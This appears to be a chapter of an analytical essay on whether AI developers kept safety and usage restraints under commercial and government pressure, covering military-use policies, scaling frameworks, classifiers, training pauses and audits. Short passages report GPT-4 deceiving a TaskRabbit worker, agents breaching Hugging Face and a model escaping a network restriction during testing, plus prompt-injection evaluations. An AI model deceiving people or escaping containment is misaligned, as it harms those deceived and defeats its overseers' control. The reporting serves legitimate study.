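Forbidding a use most directly threatens a developer's revenue when a large customer, such as a country's armed forces, wants the product for that use.

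Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's policies banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) that OpenAI had removed the second phrase. The new policies prohibited customers from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. OpenAI did not announce the deletion. In its change log for that day, it wrote only that it had updated the policies "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance".

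OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. In a later email, he explained that some national security uses fitted OpenAI's mission, such as cybersecurity tools it planned to build with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on the safety of autonomous systems who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers, thought the new wording emphasised flexibility and legality over safety. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, pointed out that it left OpenAI able to support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve weapons. She considered that distinction disingenuous because command systems are part of how weapons work.

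The old ban may already have been weak. The Intercept reported that in 2023 OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the rule against the Pentagon, and some American military personnel seemed to be using ChatGPT for paperwork. Microsoft, a major defence contractor, was reselling OpenAI's technology. After the change, OpenAI agreed in December 2024 to work with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

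OpenAI replaced its ban on military use with a narrower ban on weapons, which was still in its policies in November 2026. The version that took effect on 20 November forbids national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses unless OpenAI has reviewed and approved them. Approved customers must keep human judgment over the use of force and may not use the models for mass domestic surveillance. But the policies let OpenAI grant partners case-by-case exceptions to some of its restrictions. Outsiders don't know how many it grants, so they cannot tell how much of the original restraint is left.

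The change qualifies the idea that a precisely worded restraint is harder to loosen. OpenAI could not easily have argued that a Pentagon contract was not "military", so it deleted the phrase instead of reinterpreting it. The precise wording did not keep the rule in place, but it made the loosening visible, and a journalist noticed the deletion within two days.

Google's pledge lasted longer. In June 2018, after the staff protests over drone footage, it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but said it would continue to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. On 4 February 2025 it removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should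 lead. In place of the list, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

This counts as a dropped restraint because a general promise of oversight does not rule out any particular weapon. Google had named no condition for ending the pledge, and its explanation for doing so was close to the rivalry premise, although Google spoke more of rival countries than of rival companies.

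The pledge had held for more than six and a half years, while Amazon and Microsoft sold their services to the US military. A count of surviving restraints at the end of 2024 would have included it. Google's refusal to sell face recognition dates from the same year as the pledge and was still in force in 2026, so the same management kept one limit and gave up the other. The market for military AI had grown a great deal in the meantime, which probably explains part of the difference.

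### Anthropic's rule on Chinese-owned customers

A developer can also refuse customers because of who they are. Anthropic had already barred companies based in China, but some reached its models through subsidiaries in other countries. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China, wherever it operates.

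Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It feared that they would use its models for military purposes or to build competing AI through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another.

Anthropic's 2025 restriction on sales to Chinese-owned companies was new because it was based on ownership. Companies in China already could not use Anthropic's commercial services, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) noted, and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there either. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) therefore overstated the change when it called this the first time that a US AI company had limited sales to China. In a later statement, Anthropic called itself the only frontier company to restrict sales to companies under Chinese control.

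An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the company had forgone "several hundred million" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Both figures come from Anthropic, which has reason to give high ones when it wants to show its commitment. Its sales were running at a little over $5 billion a year in August 2025, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4% of sales.

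The rule does fairly well on the tests for a restraint kept under commercial pressure. Anthropic was already serving these customers, and they could turn to other American developers or to Chinese ones. American law restricted the export of advanced chips but did not generally forbid selling these customers access to a chatbot. Amodei was still defending the policy almost six months later. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons for it. Stopping rivals from training on its models' answers protected its product, and the company was seeking business from the American government, which approved of a hard line on China.

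### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The most expensive restraint on use began as a contract clause and became public in early 2026. Anthropic had been selling Claude to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Its contracts with the department had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human.

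The Department of War demanded that its AI suppliers accept "any lawful use". On 26 February, a day before the deadline, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. His first objection was to mass domestic surveillance, which he called incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. For example, the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. His second objection was to autonomous weapons, because he considered current AI too unreliable for them. A better model could therefore remove this objection but not the first. He accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable.

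According to Amodei, the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to lift the limits. He said the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Fortune (2026) reported that he had not left the talks but thought the department's latest wording had "made virtually no progress" on either use.

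The government carried out most of the threat. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. Within a day of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks.

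Two courts reached opposite results because Hegseth had acted under two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the department may therefore remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other agencies can still use it.

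Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

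The lost contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to a report cited by Fortune (2026), and one fund manager who had invested in the company expected no real harm. The designation was the larger danger, because it could frighten away other customers. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), though a company suing over its losses has reason to estimate them generously. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation earlier in the case, it described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

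Even at the low end, this case is better evidence than Google's refusal to sell face recognition against the premise that nothing offsets the gain from loosening restraints. The customer already had Claude and wanted the limits removed. By the customer's own account, its request was legal, and a competitor took up the work at once. Anthropic could have kept the contract and avoided the designation by accepting one phrase, but it had not given way nearly nine months later.

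The case is limited as evidence because nine months is a short time and the two exceptions were narrow. Anthropic was willing to sell Claude for almost everything else the military does. After such a public refusal, giving in would have damaged its standing with employees and with customers who had taken its side, so maintaining the refusal became easier than the original decision had been. OpenAI's policies also rule out mass domestic surveillance and require human judgment over the use of force, so the two companies differ less than their quarrel suggests. They seem to have disagreed mainly about what the contract should say and who should decide when a limit applied.

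The researchers who predicted loosening expected the pressure to come from profits and rivals, but here it came from a government that punished a company for keeping a limit. Under the appeals court's reasoning, the main advantage of gated access becomes a liability. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but they held that its motives did not matter, only that it builds restrictions into Claude and could change the model in ways that prevent it from doing work the department considers authorised. Judge Gregory Katsas warned that "overly constrained" models might shut down in the middle of a military operation.

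A commander has reason to worry about a tool that its maker can alter. But the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The court was satisfied that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, which is true of any developer that keeps its weights. If the ruling stands, developers that want military customers will have a reason to give up some control over how those customers use their models. Shevlane had counted the power to refuse a government among the benefits of that control.

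## Promises to stop or add safeguards when a model becomes dangerous

Developers have made promises about models they had not built yet. Each promise includes a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability), a test for it, and a safeguard or halt that must follow if a model reaches it. Anthropic calls these promises "conditional, or if-then, commitments" in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

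A threshold might be the ability to help someone with a little scientific training make a biological weapon. To test for it, the developer could ask two groups of volunteers to plan the work, give only one group the model, and have experts compare the plans. If the group with the model produces much better plans, the developer must install filters against weapons questions and protect the weights from theft before selling the model.

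A company gives up almost nothing when it promises to stop or add safeguards at a danger threshold, because none of its models is near that threshold yet. The promise becomes hard to keep later, when the company has a finished model that reaches the threshold and customers are waiting for it. Until then, even if the company faithfully repeats the promise, its record is little evidence of whether it can resist commercial pressure.

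### The first three frameworks

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, with advice from the testing group now called METR. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised to test their models for severe risks and take the necessary precautions, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

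Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASL) on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if access to it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, or if it completed half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities advanced beyond its safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, the company called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

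OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined four levels of risk, from low to critical, for scoring each model before and after safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and develop it further only if it scored "high" or below. A model with dangerous knowledge could therefore go on sale if safeguards lowered its score to "medium". OpenAI suggested that selling it only to trusted customers might be enough.

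Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* listed seven "Critical Capability Levels", such as enabling an amateur to carry out severe cyberattacks. If a model set off a warning before the safeguards were ready, Google would put it on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. These protocols had to keep the model from reaching the dangerous level unprotected, but the promise was still weaker than Anthropic's. A critic's post on the Effective Altruism Forum was titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

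| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Catastrophic misuse; autonomous replication | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biological threats; cyberattacks; automated AI research |
| Tests during training | At every fourfold increase in effective compute | At every twofold increase | At every sixfold increase, as an aim |
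| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | No release above "medium", no further development above "high" | Hold, or additional protocols |
| Who decides | The board approves changes, after consulting a trust | The chief executive; the board can reverse the decision | Not specified |

Effective compute is the computing power a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. The interval between tests matters because a model can pass a danger level between one test and the next. Anthropic set its alarm at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. A model just below the alarm could grow fourfold before the next test and still be at only two-thirds of the dangerous amount. Google also set its alarm at about a sixth but planned to test at every sixfold increase, so a model just below the alarm could reach the danger level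 as the next test began.

In 2023, Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from a competitor's model would not excuse one from its own. It could imagine substantially loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons, though it had not established that it had. In one trial, volunteers drafting plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 25% on average with only the internet, and 63% when they also had Opus 4.

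The new safeguards included classifiers, programs that scan questions and answers in real time and block those about such weapons. Anthropic also reported more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to approve certain kinds of access to the model weights, and a limit on outgoing data would slow any attempt to steal them.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use a web browser and other tools to carry out tasks, on 17 July 2025. It treated the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's rules required strong safeguards against misuse before it released a model with a High rating, so it added monitors for biological questions and a procedure for banning suspicious accounts.

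In both cases the developer resolved doubt in favour of caution. Tests of this kind leave a lot of room for judgment, so it could easily have declared the results inconclusive and sold the model with the old safeguards. Anthropic also moved first, when OpenAI and Google were selling comparable models without such a rating. OpenAI adopted similar safeguards within two months, whereas the rivalry premise would predict that Anthropic's competitors gained from its move and kept their own safeguards light.

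The pressure was limited, however. Hardly any paying customers want help with a biological weapon, so the developers lost almost no sales by refusing such requests. Neither company visibly delayed its launch. The safeguards were ready when the models were, so nobody learned whether Anthropic would have held back a finished model to wait for them.

Anthropic also lowered a security requirement shortly before it took effect, just when meeting it became urgent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force from 14 May, still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But it no longer required ASL-3 security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with privileged access. Eight days later Anthropic announced that it met the standard. Such insiders are very hard to stop, and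 perhaps nobody could have met the old standard at reasonable cost.

### What the weapons filters cost

The classifiers affect every customer, because they check harmless conversations too and occasionally block one by mistake. Anthropic published figures for two generations of them. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper its researchers released in January 2025, reported that their first prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power. An improved version needed 23.7% more computing power than an unguarded model and refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests. That increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant.

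A year later, Anthropic reported that its next generation of classifiers added about 1% to the computing required and refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Most of the reduction in computing came from checking in two steps. The first step screens every conversation with a test that uses the model's own internal calculations and needs very little extra computing. Only suspicious conversations go on to a classifier that needs more.

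| Published | Extra computing | Harmless requests wrongly refused, per million |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 23.7% | About 3,800 |
| January 2026 | About 1% | About 500 |

A developer that spent $1 billion a year on answering customers would have paid about $237 million extra with the earlier version and $10 million with the later one. Anthropic may not have paid the higher rate on its whole business, since it applied the safeguards only to its stronger models. Even so, a cost that large would tempt a developer to drop the safeguard, and Anthropic kept it and worked to reduce the cost.

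Gwern's point about the rising cost of human overseers applies less to automatic safeguards, which can become cheaper. A company that has promised to keep such a safeguard also has a good reason to lower its cost. By 2026 Anthropic had much less to gain from removing its classifiers than when it installed them. They count as a restraint that Anthropic kept, though the pressure to remove them was only moderate.

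### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI rewrote its framework on 15 April 2025, three months before it first applied the High rating in biology. At an international summit in Paris that February, OpenAI (2025) had told governments that it could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards. The new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has no "medium" level. Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the higher Critical level, it must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

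OpenAI had always decided for itself what score a model deserved, so replacing the score with a judgment probably made less difference than it seems to. Removing persuasion from the list of tracked dangers was a more substantial change. In 2023 OpenAI had rated a model "high" for persuasion if the model could sway people as effectively as someone able to change a whole country's politics. It now left such risks to its usage policies and its investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) pointed out that testing whether a model could spread disinformation had been mandatory and was now voluntary.

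The most disputed addition was a section on what OpenAI could do if a competitor released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI might then lower its own requirements in that area, on these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the competitor did.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It admits publicly that it is making the change.
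- Its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's, and it shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI reasons that once a dangerous model is available without safeguards, one careful company can do little to reduce the danger. This is fairly convincing when the model's weights are published, because a criminal can use the unprotected model. It is less convincing when the model is available only through its developer's own service, since that developer may soon add safeguards.

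The conditions are also easiest to meet when they are most needed. If a careless competitor has already greatly raised the risk, OpenAI's own contribution looks small, and safeguards only slightly better than the competitor's satisfy the last condition. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarises the clause under the heading "Responding to shifts in the frontier landscape". OpenAI had made the rivalry premise of the loosening argument a company rule.

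Anthropic had added a similar exception before OpenAI did, in October 2024, a year after its footnote rejecting the idea. It wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and promised in that case to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Before any of the three companies released a model under the stricter safeguards, all of them had made their promises depend on what their competitors did.

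OpenAI does not appear to have since used the clause that allows it to lower its safeguards. A company that used such a clause would have to say so, which is better than lowering its safeguards quietly. But the clause also gives the company a respectable justification in advance for lowering them.

### Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge

On 24 February 2026, in the third version of its policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell behind. Semafor reported that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors carried on.

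In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks, some with outside review. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a slightly later version, has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

Anthropic's new position closely matches that of the leader in the 2013 race model, who can be careful only when the nearest rival is far behind. Anthropic still promises to wait, but only if it is well ahead. That was unlikely in 2026, when several developers were releasing comparable models every few months.

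There is a respectable argument for the change. If Anthropic stops and nobody else does, companies that care less about safety will build the frontier models, and Anthropic will lose its influence on the industry's rules and customs. An honest company that believes this should also say so before the threshold arrives, rather than break its word afterwards. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a unilateral pledge is meant to hold even when others do not follow.

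Anthropic's pledge had lasted two years and five months, through at least two major revisions. Anthropic had named no condition for ending it. "Dropped" describes the outcome more accurately than "replaced by a narrower restraint", because the remaining promise to delay does not cover the situation the pledge was made for, in which a competitor is close and the safeguards aren't ready. As far as the public record shows, Anthropic never had to pause under the pledge before withdrawing it.

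Two days later, Amodei put a large part of Anthropic's business at risk by refusing the Department of War's terms. Within a week, the same management had given up a broad promise about future models but kept two narrow limits on an existing one. The refusal is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic gave up the promise because it always yields to pressure.

### Training pauses without a promise

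OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their training in 2026. OpenAI did so first, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test in July. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

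OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the break-in and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring increased computing use by about 20%. Anthropic's classifiers added a similar amount in early 2025.

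OpenAI paused again after a model in training got past a network restriction on 20 September. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

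Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. It said it made this decision independently of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article relaying TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic stopped promising such delays in the same year.

These pauses are evidence against the no-offset premise. OpenAI says that its pause hurt its competitive position, though it did not say by how much, and that it did not know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. The pauses were also short compared with the months between major releases, and OpenAI had reasons besides conscience to pause. Its agents had attacked another company, legislators and the press were watching, and a business has to fix systems it cannot control anyway.

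The earlier promises only partly explain the pauses. The frameworks called for a halt when a test showed a dangerous capability, whereas OpenAI stopped in September because a safeguard had failed. OpenAI's framework was still relevant to Astra, because the company had promised in 2025 to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. It had expected to update the framework before reaching that level, but was still rewriting it in mid-August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared the model Critical and described the safeguards the company considered necessary. The release began two days later.

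OpenAI can fairly claim that it kept to the wording of its promise, because it specified safeguards before continuing. But it wrote the standard for ending the halt while the halt was holding up a nearly finished product. An outside body that set the same standard would have had less reason to decide so soon that it had been met.

OpenAI has since moved towards stricter rules for the training process. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and from there to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concedes that such requirements slow releases.

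In a proposal that InfoCom covered on 1 December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, also called for common standards that would require every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed an agreed level of capability. Such standards would address the rivalry premise by removing the disadvantage of being careful. The proposal does not specify how they would be enforced. OpenAI favours basing the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

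### What outside audits found

The best-known audit of whether AI companies kept their promises covers an older set of commitments, the eight voluntary promises that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models before release and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) turned the promises into a detailed rubric and scored each company's public disclosures against it.

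OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was about 53%. Companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, and eleven scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of protection, not that the company left its weights unguarded. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, so this score probably understates what they do. The method works much better for promises to publish something, such as a report on a model's limits.

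Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the French organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practices from all twelve would score 52%, so even the highest-scoring company could improve by adopting practices its competitors already had.

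Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted OpenAI's rules by whether they demand, encourage, allow, discourage or refuse an action. They concluded that the framework leaves the chief executive free to deploy very dangerous systems. But a company may behave better than its rules require, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent when it applied the High safeguards without firm proof that they were necessary.

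The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks independent experts to grade companies on safety more broadly. In December 2025 they gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No other company got more than a D. The institute is not neutral, since its president, Max Tegmark, had criticized OpenAI's clause on rivals, but the experts base their grades on published indicators.

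Google offers a simple example of a promise that outsiders could check. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish the model's safety report until weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them. The dispute was partly about whether offering an "experimental" version to the public counts as a release. A company that chooses its own labels has an advantage in such disputes.

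All these audits rely on what companies publish. Future audits may be able to examine more, because in September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months to examine, among other things, whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developer.

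OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the access Altman had promised. OpenAI gives each team only the resources it judges necessary for the agreed questions. If thezvi is right, within about two months OpenAI had narrowed its pledge to admit auditors.

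### Whether a promise that can be edited is a restraint

Each company may rewrite its framework, and each said so from the beginning. Anthropic expected most changes to be small, such as adding a level. OpenAI called its framework "a living document". Google DeepMind has published four versions in less than two years and released the most recent without an announcement, according to the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

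Developers need some freedom to revise these promises. Nobody in 2023 knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities very well, and a company that could never correct a bad test would have to ignore it or stop work for no reason. Several revisions also added duties. Google DeepMind (2025) recommended levels of protection against theft for each dangerous capability, whereas the first version had not matched these levels to particular dangers.

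A promise that a company can edit can still restrain it if breaking the promise would hurt the company more than never having made it. Staff plan around the promise, as Anthropic's did when they prepared the ASL-3 safeguards well before any model needed them. Journalists and former employees also compare versions. When Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge, it had to explain publicly a decision that would have needed no explanation without the pledge. That pressure was evidently too weak to save the pledge, but a smaller and less burdensome obligation, such as the classifiers, survived.

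The timing of an edit is therefore more informative than the fact that a company made one. A company that changes a rule long before any model approaches the threshold may be acting on what it has learned, but a change made a week before the rule takes effect, like Anthropic's new definition of which thieves it had to stop, deserves suspicion even if the argument for it is good. OpenAI's clause on rivals falls somewhere in between, because the company wrote it when it already expected its models to reach the High level soon.

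Vague wording can weaken a promise just as an edit can. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, without the safeguards against a misbehaving model that its framework required. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the rule was ambiguously worded and applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. The framework supports either reading, because it lists the safeguards without that condition but mentions long-range autonomy in the description of the danger beside them.

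The accusation mattered more than earlier ones because California had begun to enforce such promises a month before. The state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Developers may change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law therefore lets a company withdraw a promise without penalty, and the fine for breaking one is tiny for a company with billions in revenue.

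Legal enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet what it calls the "baseline legal requirements" of California's law and the European Union's code of practice. It overlaps only partly with the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may have separated the two just to keep its documents organized, but doing so could also leave its more demanding promises outside the document California can enforce.

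## Testing dangerous capabilities in isolation

A developer that has promised stronger safeguards for dangerous models must find out which of its models are dangerous. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could do serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping to make a biological weapon, if someone asked it to. Evaluators run many of these tests in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from outside systems, so that a model that succeeds harms nobody. This isolation is a restraint because it limits what the model can reach during the test.

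### One test from start to finish

A common test of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag exercise, which AI developers borrowed from contests between human hackers. It has five steps:

1. Choose the ability. The developer picks one that its safety rules cover, in this case breaking into computers.
2. Build an isolated task. Engineers set up a small network for a made-up company, hide a secret piece of text (the "flag") on one of its machines, and close every connection to the outside except the one to the model.
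3. Run the model. It receives the scenario and some tools, and tries to retrieve the flag by any method it likes. The evaluators repeat this many times.
4. Score the attempts. A program checks whether the model returned the right text, and the evaluators work out how many tasks it solved.
5. Decide on release. A low score lets the developer go ahead with its usual safeguards, while a high one calls for stronger safeguards, fewer customers or a delay.

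Evaluators usually switch off the filters that stop ordinary customers from using a model for hacking, because the filters would hide what the model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that switching them off is safe only if the test environment contains the model.

The third step takes time because evaluators need many attempts to estimate a model's success rate. A model that fails ten times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and evaluators need about 300 straight failures to lower that limit to 1%. Even a low success rate can matter, because an attacker whose model succeeds in one attempt out of ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

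Isolation costs a developer less than withholding a product because it restricts testing, not sales. No customer would pay for a model to attack strangers during testing, so isolation fails the demand test for a restraint under commercial pressure. A developer that keeps its sandboxes closed therefore provides little evidence that it can resist such pressure. Longer testing does face commercial pressure, because each extra week a finished model spends with evaluators delays revenue and gives rivals a chance to launch first. If the loosening argument is right, developers should shorten tests well before they open sandboxes.

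### From GPT-4 to the government institutes

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let a small team at the Alignment Research Center test whether the model could obtain money, copy itself to new servers and avoid being shut down on its own. The team, which later became METR, found that the versions it tested could not, but it had no access to the final model and could not train GPT-4 further for the tasks.

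In the best-known episode from those tests, GPT-4 was not isolated from the public. It asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. The worker was a real person outside the experiment, so only the researchers' oversight contained the model.

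Google DeepMind published a broader set of tests in March 2024. Mary Phuong and colleagues tested its Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, hacking, spreading without human help, and reasoning about themselves. They divided long tasks into milestones, so a model that failed a task could still get credit for partial progress. When a model got stuck, they could have an expert pick the best of several next steps it proposed, and they measured this help in bits. Picking one of four options counted as two bits. The models solved some simple hacking challenges and did best at persuasion. The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs.

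By 2025 governments were running such tests themselves. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the leading models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. That year it had also tested the first model to complete tasks meant for experts with more than ten years' experience. Success rates on simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

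The American government's counterpart tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. It planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read in simulated workplaces. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow the instructions as those using leading American models. Both institutes also tried to break developers' safeguards, and Anthropic credits them with making its systems materially more secure.

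As the scores rose, sandboxes had to be sealed better. In 2023 a badly sealed sandbox was fairly safe, because the models could hardly have exploited a gap. The record of isolation up to 2025 is therefore weak evidence that developers built their sandboxes well.

### More tests, less time

Testing for dangerous capabilities became routine at the large developers. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how OpenAI and Google DeepMind combine automated tests with "red-teaming", in which people deliberately try to get past a model's safeguards. The volume of testing also grew. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with 40 challenges, and in July 2026 it had 141,006 test runs to check for unintended internet access.

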